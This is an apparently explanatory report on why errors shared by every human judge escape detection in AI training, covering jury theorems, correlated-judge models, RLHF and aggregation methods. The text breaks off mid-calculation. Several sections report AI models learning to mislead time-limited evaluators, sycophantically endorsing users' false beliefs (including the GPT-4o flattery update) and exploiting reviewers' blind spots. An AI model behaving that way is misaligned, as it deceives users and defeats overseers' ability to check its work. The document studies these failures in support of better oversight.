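# Detecting errors that every human overseer shares

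## What a shared error is, and why agreement does not reveal it

AI developers rely on human judgment to train their models and check their outputs. A shared error is a wrong judgment that every available human judge makes on the same question in the same direction. A judge here is the person whose verdict counts, or a model standing in for that person. People usually check a doubtful judgment by asking more people, but this does not expose a shared error because the additional people make the same mistake.

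Suppose a company is training a chatbot, and its reviewers read pairs of answers and pick the better one. A user has asked why an aeroplane's wing produces lift. According to one answer, the air going over the curved top has farther to travel, so it must speed up to meet the air from below at the back edge. According to the other, the wing turns the airflow downwards, and the two streams don't have to meet. The first explanation is false (the air over the top actually reaches the back edge sooner), but it is tidy and every reviewer remembers it from school, so they all pick it. The company's records then show perfect agreement, and training on them makes the chatbot more likely to give the false explanation.

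### What averaging removes

A judge can miss the truth through random noise: the same reviewer, on another day, would have given a different score. A judge can also have a personal bias, such as a habit of marking long answers up. A shared error differs from both because it sits in everyone's score at once. If judges give numerical scores, the score from judge i is

Jᵢ = T + S + eᵢ

Here T is the ground truth, the correct answer regardless of what the judges think. S is the error that all judges share, and eᵢ is judge i's own bias plus day-to-day noise. The average over n judges is T + S plus the average of the eᵢ. If the eᵢ are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, their average has a standard deviation of σ/√n, and the panel's expected squared error is S² + σ²/n. Adding judges shrinks σ²/n but does not change S².

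If an answer deserves 4 out of 10 and all judges share a tendency to overrate it by 3 points, with individual scatter of 2 points, one judge will give it about 7, give or take 2. Averaging the scores of a hundred judges reduces the scatter to 0.2, but the average is still about 7, because every score includes the same 3-point error.

Comparing the judges with each other does not reveal the shared error S either, because subtracting one judge's score from another's cancels both T and S and leaves only the difference between their individual errors, eᵢ − eⱼ. A panel that overrates a 4-point answer by 3 points gives the same scores as an accurate panel judging a 7-point answer. This ambiguity is the core of a more general impossibility proof.

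### Condorcet's theorem and correlated votes

The mathematical case for asking more people goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* states it for a choice between two options, one of them correct. The theorem assumes that every judge has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that the judges are right or wrong independently of each other. Under those conditions, the majority of an odd-numbered panel is more likely to be right the larger the panel, and its accuracy approaches certainty. If each judge is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time on a panel of three, about 75% on a panel of eleven, and about 98% on a panel of 101.

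The same arithmetic makes a majority less reliable than a single judge when each judge is more likely to be wrong than right. If each has only a 40% chance of being right on a misleading question, a majority of 101 independent judges is wrong about 98% of the time. McCaul (2026) notes in *The Phases of Hierarchy* that averaging more independent inputs makes the mean more precise without shifting it, while under majority rule a small bias becomes more likely to decide the outcome as the group grows.

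Condorcet's theorem requires judges' votes to be independent, and keeping the judges apart does not ensure this. The reviewers of the answer about wings may never have met, but the same schoolbook explanation shaped all their votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several such common causes: shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared circumstances such as noise or heat. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that annotators' working conditions shift their labels systematically, and that the distortion persists through training.

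Modern versions of the theorem usually assume conditional independence, meaning that once the true answer is fixed, one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, show why this assumption is too strong for most real panels. An observer who knows that a defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors voted "not guilty" will infer that the evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh juror to be wrong too. In Dietrich and List's model, the truth affects the votes only through the evidence, and each juror is better than chance at reading the evidence as an ideal observer would. They prove that as the jury grows, the majority's accuracy converges to the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If the evidence misleads in one case out of ten, no jury of any size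 does better than 90% in the long run, because adding jurors corrects mistakes in reading the evidence but not errors in the evidence itself.

A standard formula from survey statistics puts a number on the loss. Let ρ be the correlation between two judges' mistakes across questions: 0 if the mistakes are unrelated, 1 if the judges always err together. Each vote is right with probability p, so its variance is p(1 − p), and each pair of votes has covariance ρp(1 − p). *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) goes through the derivation: adding up the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances and dividing by n² gives the average vote a variance of p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. An independent panel of m votes would have variance p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal gives

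effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.2, the 101 judges are equivalent to 101/21, or about 4.8, independent ones, and 1,001 judges are equivalent to 4.98. The formula levels off at 1/ρ, so at this correlation no number of judges is equivalent to more than five independent ones. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives an approximation for converting effective votes into majority accuracy. For 4.8 votes at p = 0.6, it yields about 67%, compared with 98% for 101 independent judges.

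That 67% is only a rough guide, because the same correlation can arise in different ways. Suppose each judge has an 82% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 38% chance on the other half. Overall accuracy is 60%, ρ is 0.2, and a majority of 101 judges is right only about half the time. Now suppose each judge has a 71% chance of being right on four questions in five and a 16% chance on the rest. Overall accuracy and ρ are unchanged, but the majority is right about 80% of the time. A large panel's accuracy depends on how often most of its members get a question wrong, and ρ alone does not determine that.

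Correlations this high do occur. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven model families label the logical relation between pairs of sentences. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine gave the same label, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, where independence would predict about 0.02%. Kohli estimates a higher figure for human panels, with ten labels per item equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. But the answer key was the majority label of 100 human annotators, so anything most of them got wrong counts as correct, and the human figure leaves out the errors that most people share. Measuring ρ for shared human error requires an answer key from another source.

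### Training on human approval

In the wing example, the reviewers' mistake ended up in the chatbot's behaviour. This usually happens through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes as currently the dominant way to shape a language model after its initial training on text. Human annotators rank several of the model's outputs. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to assign numerical scores that predict those rankings, and then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring outputs.

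Correctness, human approval and the reward model's score are therefore separate quantities. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) explicitly distinguishes them and notes that weaknesses in human approval carry over to the score. If all annotators prefer the false account of lift, a reward model that scores it higher has correctly predicted their preferences, and more data of the same kind would only increase the model's confidence in that prediction.

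Optimisation then enlarges the effect. In the standard idealised description, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the optimisation, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If the chatbot initially gives the false explanation 20% of the time, and that explanation scores one point more than the true one, training raises the share of false explanations to about 40% at β = 1 and about 83% at β = 3. A simpler method, best-of-N, draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With N = 10, it would return the false explanation 89% of the time.

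Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this mechanism for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to endorse a user's false belief. They prove that optimisation makes such answers more frequent exactly when agreement with the user is positively correlated with exponentially weighted reward among the untrained model's outputs. They took factual questions to which a user had attached a wrong suggestion, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Best-of-N selection increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. One explanation they propose for the higher scores is that raters share the user's misconception, which would be a shared error in the strict sense. Another is that raters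 like a supportive tone even when they know the user is wrong. The experiment does not distinguish between the two.

Training can also concentrate shared errors through selection, even without any preference for false answers. Suppose that out of 100 draft answers, 50 are correct, 30 contain a mistake that reviewers notice, and 20 contain a mistake that all of them miss. Training against the reviewers' verdicts removes the 30. The error rate falls from 50% to 29%, but approval rises from 70% to 100%, and all the remaining mistakes are ones that every reviewer misses. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, expect the same concentration of errors in safety research done by AI agents. Wrongly rejecting good answers seems to do less harm than wrongly accepting bad ones. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that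 systematic false rejections tend to delay learning, while false acceptances that a model can exploit may stall learning at a poor level or make it collapse.

It is less clear how strongly ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Wen and colleagues reported that after RLHF, time-limited evaluators accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on a reading task and 18 on a programming task. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the study's code. They found that the training process for the reading task had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of examples no longer contained the information needed to answer, and that the reward model was not given the story at all. When they fixed this in one of the reading setups, with a newer model and some other changes, training raised accuracy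 from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluation, and they accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, but Wen and colleagues' effect sizes are not safe to rely on.

A deployed system has shown the general mechanism. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the change as noticeable, and the company began to reverse it three days later. According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that the changes had weakened its main reward signal. People can recognise flattery, but they don't complain about a false explanation of how wings produce lift if they already believe it.

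### Existence, location and correction

"Detecting" a shared error can mean learning that one exists, finding out which judgments it affects, or replacing those judgments with right ones. A method may do one of these without the others. Suppose a company has 10,000 reviewed answers and picks 200 at random for laboratory tests that establish whether each answer is right. The tests contradict the unanimous reviewers on 12. The company now knows that shared errors exist and that they affect perhaps 6% of the collection, so it should trust unanimous approval less than it did. It has found 12 of the errors, but about 600 more are probably in the remaining 9,800 answers, and it cannot tell from the test results alone which answers those are.

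Locating an error is enough to correct it only when there are two possible answers, since if "yes" is wrong, the answer is "no". For an explanation of lift or a computer program, knowing that the approved version is wrong is not enough to identify the right one. Locating the error is still useful for some purposes, because a developer can then drop the item from the training data or hold back a decision that rests on it.

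### Errors of fact and disagreements about values

All of this assumes that the questions being judged have correct answers. The jury theorems require a standard of correctness that does not depend on the vote, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics often doubt whether political and moral questions have one. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute on systematic human error in training signals, explicitly assumes that outputs have some quality that is knowable in theory, even if nobody can discern it immediately.

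Many judgments that developers collect are matters of preference. One user wants a detailed answer that another finds wordy, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that such tasks may have no single correct preference. The subtitle of *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* lists "evidence" and "authority" as separate models of annotation. Annotators who supply evidence about a fact can all be mistaken. But if they have the authority to decide, as people do about the tone in which they want to be addressed, their agreement settles the question, and no shared error is possible. Averaging judgments about values can also mislead, since a single moderate answer may conceal several groups with incompatible views, as *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues. Many questions involve both facts and values. Whether a health service should fund a treatment depends on whether the treatment works,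 which every judge may get wrong, and on how to weigh one patient's claim against another's, where a laboratory result cannot show that the judges are wrong.

Researchers have proposed several types of methods for detecting errors of fact. Some use only human judgments, either comparing judges or checking whether one judge's answers are consistent. Payment schemes and prediction markets reward people for reporting what others have missed. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. Gold tasks test judges on questions whose answers are known from another source. Outside signals, such as a measurement, a computer-checked proof or a model's internal state, provide evidence that does not depend on a human verdict.

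## What can be proved from human judgments alone

A company that has only its reviewers' verdicts can sometimes prove that a reviewer has made a mistake, but without further assumptions it cannot prove that the reviewers have not all made the same one. A short argument about two possible worlds shows why, and much of the theory in this area is about which extra assumptions would make such a proof possible.

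### Two worlds with the same reviews

Suppose an answer is labeled "correct", and reviewers check the label one after another without seeing each other's verdicts. If the label is right, each reviewer endorses it with probability 0.9. If the label is wrong, each reviewer is just as likely to endorse it because they share a misconception. In both cases, the probability of five endorsements in a row is 0.9⁵, about 59%, and the probability of four endorsements followed by a rejection is 0.9⁴ × 0.1, about 6.6%. Every other sequence of verdicts is also equally likely in the two cases.

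Under Bayes' rule, the odds that the label is right, given the reviews, are the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio of the reviews' probabilities in the two worlds. Here that ratio is always 1, so someone who thought the two worlds equally likely at the start should still think so after a thousand reviews. No cleverer way of combining the votes helps, because any rule for accepting labels based on the reviews accepts equally often in both worlds. A rule that accepts 99% of the right labels therefore also accepts 99% of the wrong labels that the misconception makes look right.

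A method that assumes conditional independence does not account for the misconception. It assumes that each reviewer endorses any wrong label with probability 0.1, so each endorsement multiplies the odds that the label is correct by 0.9/0.1, or 9. Five endorsements raise even odds to 59,049 to 1. Rejections slow this only slightly, because each one cancels a single endorsement and there are nine endorsements for every rejection.

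If reviewers who are free of the misconception reject most wrong labels, a long run of endorsements for a label rules out an ordinary slip. Either the label is correct or the reviewers share the misconception. To tell which, the company must know how common such misconceptions are, and it cannot learn that from the reviews.

### Reviewing again and labelling afresh

Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, studied a company that can keep paying for more checks on a label. The two unknowns in their model are whether the label is right and whether a constant bias affects the checking. In the model, w measures how well reviewers tell right labels from wrong ones, and d measures how strongly the bias inclines them to endorse the label. The sum of w and d is the log-odds of an endorsement (the natural logarithm of the odds). The percentages below are for w = 2.2 and d = 4.4.

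| | No bias | Bias towards the label |
|---|---|---|
| Label right | w (90%) | w + d (99.9%) |
| Label wrong | −w (10%) | d − w (90%) |

The two worlds of the earlier argument are the two 90% cells, which match exactly when d = 2w. Even without an exact match, a method that assumes independence can become falsely certain. Yang and colleagues prove that if d is greater than w, so that biased reviewers endorse a wrong label more often than not, such a method becomes more and more certain of the wrong label as reviews accumulate.

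Including the bias in the calculation prevents this, but it does not establish whether the label is right. When d = 2w, enough reviews rule out the 10% and 99.9% cells but do not change the odds between the two 90% cells. Suppose the company initially gives the label a 70% chance of being right and the bias a 30% chance of being active, and treats the two as unrelated. "Right without bias" then starts at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and "wrong with bias" at 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If the label is in fact wrong and the bias active, the company's confidence in the label settles at 0.49/0.58, or 84%. That is better than near-certainty, but it depends on the initial 30% estimate, which the company cannot check by collecting more reviews.

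A near match is almost as bad, because the information in each review is proportional to the square of the difference in log-odds. If biased reviewers endorsed the wrong label 91.7% of the time instead of 90%, the company would need about 1,850 reviews on average to shift the odds by a factor of 20. It would also have to know both percentages in advance.

A company can learn more from a fresh label, which it gets by having someone answer the question anew, and then compares with the label it holds. Yang and colleagues prove that this provides evidence whenever the bias, relative to people's skill, affects fresh labelling and inspection by different amounts. In one of their numerical examples, inspectors endorse the existing label 73% of the time whether it is right and unbiased or wrong and biased. A fresh label agrees with it 77% of the time in the first case but only 40% in the second,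 so a single disagreement multiplies the odds of a biased error by about 2.6. If the bias affects both tasks equally, the fresh label provides no evidence. This seems more likely for a misconception learned at school, because people answering afresh would start from the same belief.

The best check to choose also depends on whether errors and biases tend to occur together. Yang and colleagues compare two situations in which the label has a 50% chance of being wrong and the bias has a 50% chance of being active. In the first, the bias is almost always active when the label is wrong and almost never when it is right, so inspection is nearly useless and a fresh label is the best choice. In the second, the bias is almost always active when the label is right, and inspection works well. A company that tracks the two probabilities separately cannot tell these situations apart.

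Their experiments used language models as reviewers, and in one case the fresh label was wrong. *The Hobbit* was published on 21 September 1937, and the original label correctly marked a claim denying this as refuted. But the researchers had given the inspecting and relabelling models a background note with the wrong date, and both accepted the claim. The system switched to the wrong label, which had an estimated 76% chance of being right. It recovered only because it then used an arbitrating model that looked up evidence without seeing the note. Existing data also contain an almost exact example of the two-worlds case. On a deliberately misleading part of LLMBar, a test of AI judges, follow-up judgments supported right initial choices 68.8% of the time and wrong ones 68.5%.

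### Estimating error rates without an answer key

A company usually has thousands of labels, and it can learn things from patterns across them that it can't learn from the reviews of a single label. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates from patient records even when nobody knows the patients' true answers. Their procedure starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority's, and estimates each observer's error rates from how often they depart from it. It then uses those error rates to revise the guess, giving more weight to the observers who seem more reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

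The accuracy of three judges can be calculated from how often they agree with each other, if they answer yes/no questions and make their mistakes independently. If judge i is right with probability pᵢ, then aᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1 is that judge's edge over guessing. For judges i and j, the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement equals aᵢaⱼ. Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Then a₁a₂ = 0.48, a₁a₃ = 0.32 and a₂a₃ = 0.24, so a₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. This gives a₁ = 0.8, which means the first judge is 90% accurate. The same calculation gives 80% for the second judge and 70% for the third.

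This calculation relies on two assumptions. The first is needed to rule out the negative square root, which would make the judges 10%, 20% and 30% accurate and reverse every true answer. The votes fit both solutions equally well. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists the usual assumptions for excluding the reversed one: that every judge is right at least half the time, that the average judge is, or that one particular judge is. The second assumption is conditional independence, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies as the model's key assumption.

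Shared errors violate conditional independence, but they can do so without leaving a trace in the votes. Suppose that on 80% of questions each of three judges is right 95% of the time, while on the other 20% a common misconception makes each of them wrong 95% of the time. Each judge is 77% accurate overall, well above chance. But any two judges agree on 90.5% of both kinds of question, so the calculation gives each judge an accuracy of 95%, which is how often each judge's answer matches what the judges collectively believe. Three independent, 95% accurate judges would produce the same pattern of votes on a test whose answer key contained the misconception, so checking the votes for leftover correlation would find none.

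Medical statisticians face the same problem when they evaluate diagnostic tests without a perfect reference test. They can add terms for dependence between the tests, but each term adds an unknown. Three yes/no tests produce eight patterns of results, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. Even without dependence terms, there are already seven unknowns, namely the share of patients with the disease and two error rates per test. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, explain that with the extra terms the data no longer contain enough information for a unique estimate. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends deciding beforehand which tests are dependent, ideally from knowledge of how they work. Independence can still be a tolerable approximation.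 According to *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, wrongly assuming it biases the estimates, but does much less harm than treating one imperfect test as infallible.

### Models of correlated judges

Two recent methods, both designed for panels of AI judges, build the correlation into the model. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) separates the quality of an answer from influences that sway several judges at once, such as length or style. It can do this if those influences affect some judges more strongly than others. The only change to the earlier formula for a judge's score is that each judge i has one sensitivity, aᵢ, to the true quality T and another, bᵢ, to the shared error S.

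Jᵢ = aᵢT + bᵢS + eᵢ

T and S cannot be separated if all judges have the same sensitivity to T and the same sensitivity to S. But if length impresses some judges more than others, the correlations between their scores contain two patterns. CARE finds these patterns by splitting a matrix of the statistical dependences between judges into two parts, one for direct links between particular judges and one for hidden influences on many of them.

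The method must still identify which pattern is quality. By default, Zhao and colleagues pick the strongest influence that the judges share, so if a bias is stronger than quality, the method treats the bias as quality. For such cases they suggest using a small set of human-rated answers or picking the influence spread most evenly over the judges. Neither helps much against a misconception that the human raters also hold and that affects all the judges evenly. Their proof for numerical scores also requires the patterns of quality and bias to be nearly orthogonal. If quality raises every judge's score, an orthogonal bias must raise some judges' scores and lower others, so the proof doesn't cover an error that pushes all the judges the same way.

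CARE works well when its assumptions hold. On 12 public benchmarks, it cut the error of the combined scores by up to 26.8% relative to a majority vote. On a collection of peer reviews, one of the hidden influences it found had a correlation of 0.49 with review length. But many of the benchmarks take human ratings or preferences as the truth, so while the results show that CARE can remove AI judges' departures from human opinion, they don't show that it can remove errors in that opinion.

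Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, describe yes/no votes with the Ising model, originally a model of magnetism. It has a term for each judge's own leaning and one for each pair's tendency to vote alike, which may depend on the true answer. They prove that even when every judge is better than chance, a method that assumes independence can keep a fixed error rate no matter how many judges it uses, while the ideal rule for their model becomes almost perfect as judges are added.

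In one example, a large panel votes on whether answers are harmful, and half of them are. About 30% of the judges flag a harmless answer. When an answer is harmful, 90% of the judges flag it four times in five, and only 10% flag it otherwise. The average judge therefore flags 74% of harmful answers and 30% of harmless ones, which is better than chance, but the majority vote still misses one harmful answer in five. The ideal rule flags any answer whose vote is more lopsided than 80 to 20 in either direction. It catches nearly all the harmful answers because they split the panel 90 to 10 one way or the other, while harmless answers split it about 70 to 30.

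In this example the shared error does affect the pattern of votes, but recognizing it requires an assumption about the judges. The votes show three groups of answers, flagged by 10%, 30% and 90% of the judges. They don't show that the 10% group is harmful. That conclusion comes from the model's assumption about how judges behave when an answer is harmful, and a company that assumed the opposite would draw the opposite conclusion from the same votes. Balasubramanian and colleagues also point out that their proofs concern the ideal rule for a known model and have not yet been extended to the procedures that learn the model from votes.

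In practice, the learned version was more accurate than voting. With six language models as judges, it scored 90% on judging whether a passage answers a question, against 82% for a weighted majority vote. It scored 79% against 72% on spotting toxic comments, and 68% against 61% on checking summaries. In the toxicity test, a comment counts as toxic if at least half of the human annotators marked it as toxic, so the test cannot detect a mistake that most people make.

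### What a contradiction proves

Unlike comparing judges, checking their answers for consistency can catch an error that all of them make. Suppose every reviewer believes that wings produce lift only because the air has farther to travel over the curved top. They also accept that, if so, a wing flying upside down would be pushed towards the ground, and they believe that aerobatic pilots fly level upside down. These three beliefs cannot all be true, which proves that the reviewers have made at least one mistake, even though they agree on everything. The contradiction doesn't prove which belief is false, and a reviewer could restore consistency by deciding that the pilots must be using some trick.

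In the 1930s, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined exactly when judgments given as probabilities are consistent. He treated a judge's probability for a statement as the price at which the judge will buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if the statement is true. The probabilities are coherent if no set of trades at these prices would make the judge lose money whatever happens. A judge who gives a claim a 70% chance and its denial a 45% chance is incoherent, because someone can sell the judge both tickets for £1.15 and exactly one of them will pay £1.

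By de Finetti's theorem, a judge's probabilities are coherent exactly when they are a weighted average of lists that describe logically possible worlds. Each list has a one for every statement that is true in that world and a zero for every statement that is false. For a claim and its denial, the possible lists are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so coherent probabilities must add up to one.

A related result shows that if the penalty for a forecast is its squared distance from the truth, every incoherent set of probabilities has a coherent alternative with a lower penalty in every possible world. For example, replacing 70% for a claim and 45% for its negation with 62.5% and 37.5% lowers the total penalty from 0.293 to 0.281 if the claim is true, and from 0.793 to 0.781 if it is false. The improvement is certain but small, and the judge learns nothing about whether the claim is true.

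The theorem also implies that a judge who is completely certain of the wrong world is perfectly coherent, because a single possible world counts as a weighted average with all the weight on one list. For example, a reviewer might believe the schoolbook account of lift, deny that aeroplanes can fly level upside down, deny that a flat wing could produce lift, and answer every further question to match. These answers will never contradict each other, because they are all true in some logically possible world. To find the error, the company needs evidence from outside the reviewer's answers, such as watching an aeroplane fly upside down. Consistency checks therefore find a misconception only if it conflicts with something else the judge accepts.

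### Alarms from disagreement

Disagreement between judges is also a contradiction, and counting disagreements can prove that a judge is less accurate than required. Suppose two judges each give yes/no verdicts on 100 answers, and the company requires each to be at least 80% accurate. If both meet the requirement, they make at most 40 mistakes in total. Exactly one judge is wrong whenever they disagree, so if they disagree on 45 answers, at least one has failed the requirement. This proof needs no answer key and does not assume that the judges' errors are independent.

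*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) develops this idea for two-way classifications, and *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends it to verdicts with more categories, such as "A is better", "B is better" and "tie". The company doesn't know how many answers truly belong in each category, so the method goes through every possible set of totals and checks whether all the judges could meet the requirement given their verdicts. The alarm goes off if no set of totals makes this possible. It never goes off by mistake, provided the questions have right answers, but it does not identify the judge at fault.

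The published demonstration is less convincing than the principle. It uses 25 comparisons of chatbot answers from the MT-Bench benchmark, which GPT-4 and a group of researchers had graded. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that no answer key would put both graders above 50% in all three categories. But a key with 7 wins for the first chatbot, 13 for the second and 5 ties is compatible with all the published counts. Under that key, GPT-4 could score 71%, 77% and 100% in the three categories and the researchers 57%, 100% and 60%, so the alarm should not have gone off.

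The logical test also cannot detect errors when judges agree, since two judges with identical verdicts could both be perfect. Corrada-Emmanuel notes that logic cannot reveal the mistake when all the experts accept the same wrong answer key. The same test can be applied to an official answer key by treating it as another judge. If the key conflicts with the other judges, something is wrong, but the error may be in the key.

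### Separating values from biases

Developers also study human choices to learn what people want, but it is similarly unclear whether a choice reflects a person's values or their biases. Reviewers who keep choosing the longer of two answers may value detail, or they may want short answers and be too easily impressed by length. A system that learns from their choices should give them longer answers in the first case and shorter ones in the second.

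*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as two parts. The reward function R states how good each action is for the person in each situation. The planner p is everything, rational or not, that turns those values into behaviour, so the behaviour is p(R). The paper proves that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because a planner can produce the observed behaviour whatever the reward. The reviewers' choices are therefore compatible with loving detail, hating it, or being indifferent to it. Watching them for longer doesn't help, since the result holds even for an observer who can predict everything they will do.

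When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and they show that choosing the simplest doesn't reliably identify the right one. If a planner p and a reward function R explain a person's behaviour, so do their negatives, in which the person wants the opposite of R and always acts against those wants. In any reasonable programming language, the negated version is only slightly longer. An explanation with no values at all, in which the person just follows a fixed set of habits, is also about as short as any explanation can be.

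They then argue that the sensible account of a person's values and biases must be longer than these empty ones, because it contains much detail about which choices are mistakes. This is a conjecture and is open to challenge. An account can be long and still be the shortest way to generate something as complicated as human behaviour. By the same reasoning, physicists would also seem unable to separate the laws of nature from the universe's starting conditions, which few people would accept. But these objections don't affect the result about negatives. Even if the sensible account is the shortest of all, its negative is nearly as short, and a system that picked the negative would work against everything the person wants.

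The main reply is that modest extra assumptions may be enough, and Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope so. They observe that people constantly judge each other's choices irrational and often agree, so people must share assumptions that they did not get from watching behaviour. One such assumption is that the merits of two answers don't depend on which is shown first. If reviewers choose answer A 80% of the time when it comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second, then under this assumption the 40-point gap is a bias and the reviewers mildly prefer A. Without the assumption, the same choices could come from people who value being shown A first.

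An assumption of this kind is only as reliable as the judgment of the people who make it. Armstrong and Mindermann note that psychologists discovered many biases only recently and that people are partly blind to their own. A test also reveals only the bias it was designed for. For example, swapping the order of the two answers about wings would not expose the reviewers' error, because they would prefer the schoolbook explanation in either position.

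## Payment schemes and prediction markets: what can be proved

A reviewer who knows that the schoolbook explanation of lift is false may approve it anyway, because dissent takes effort and looks like a mistake when everyone else agrees. A company can pay such reviewers to speak up, but how well this works depends on what the company checks their answers against.

### Paying for accurate forecasts

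If the company will eventually learn the right answer, it can ask people for a probability and pay them by a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a payment. A rule is proper, as Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) define it in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, if forecasters can never expect to earn more by reporting something other than their true belief. The logarithmic rule, for example, pays log q, where q is the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. (The logarithms here are natural ones. They are never positive, so the sponsor adds a fixed fee.) A forecaster who gives a claim a probability p of being true, but reports q, expects to earn

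p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The slope of this expression is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above it, so the best report is q = p. Someone who is 80% confident in a claim expects a payment of −0.50 from reporting 80%, −0.59 from reporting 60% and −0.64 from reporting 95%. People who know more also expect to earn more. *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* shows that if the sponsor multiplies the payment by a constant, that constant is the price of each unit of information.

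In a prediction market, people trade tickets that pay £1 if a claim is true. Someone who gives the claim an 80% chance expects to profit by buying below 80p, and the buying pushes the price up. A market scoring rule has the same effect without tickets. Forecasters take turns replacing the current forecast, and each receives the new forecast's score minus the old one's. Under the logarithmic rule, raising the forecast from 50% to 80% earns 0.47 if the claim is true and loses 0.92 if it is false.

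Suppose tickets on the schoolbook account of lift trade at 95p, and a wind-tunnel test will settle the market. An engineer who knows that the account is false can make a twentyfold return by buying the opposite tickets at 5p and collecting £1 for each. These purchases move the price towards the truth, whereas one dissenter would barely affect a majority vote.

### When people decide the outcome

Now suppose the reviewers' verdict, rather than the wind tunnel, settles the market. The engineer is 99% sure the account is false, but expects the reviewers to uphold it with 95% probability. The payment depends on the verdict, so by the same proof the engineer maximizes the expected score by reporting 95%. Reporting 1%, the engineer's actual probability that the account is true, would lower the expected score from −0.20 to −4.38.

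More generally, let p be a forecaster's probability that a claim is true, a the chance that the reviewers uphold it if it is true, and b the chance that they uphold it if it is false. The best forecast is then

pa + (1 − p)b

If a and b are equal, as in the two-worlds argument, this equals a regardless of what the forecaster knows about the claim. Offering more money would attract people who are better at predicting the reviewers, but the price would still contain no information about whether the claim is true.

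### Answers that are more popular than expected

In 2004 Dražen Prelec, a researcher at MIT, proposed a payment scheme called the Bayesian truth serum for questions whose true answer nobody will observe. Respondents give their own answer and also predict what share of people will choose each answer. A respondent who chooses answer k receives

log(x̄ₖ/ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ log(yⱼ/x̄ⱼ)

Here x̄ⱼ is the share of people who chose answer j, yⱼ is this respondent's prediction of that share, and ȳⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The first term rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The sum penalizes inaccurate predictions, and the positive number α sets the penalty's weight. Under Prelec's assumptions, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) note in *Incentivizing Evaluation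 via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that this guarantee requires an infinite number of respondents.

The same two questions can also help find the right answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted. One example question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because the city is large and famous, but the capital is Harrisburg.

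In one version of their model, 20 people in 21 would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and two in three vote yes if it isn't. Everyone knows these two rates and initially gives "yes" a 7/12 chance. Each person then takes their own inclination to vote yes or no as evidence. By Bayes' rule, yes voters end up 2/3 sure of their answer and no voters 5/6 sure of theirs. They predict the yes vote by weighting the two rates accordingly:

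Yes voters: 2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 6/7

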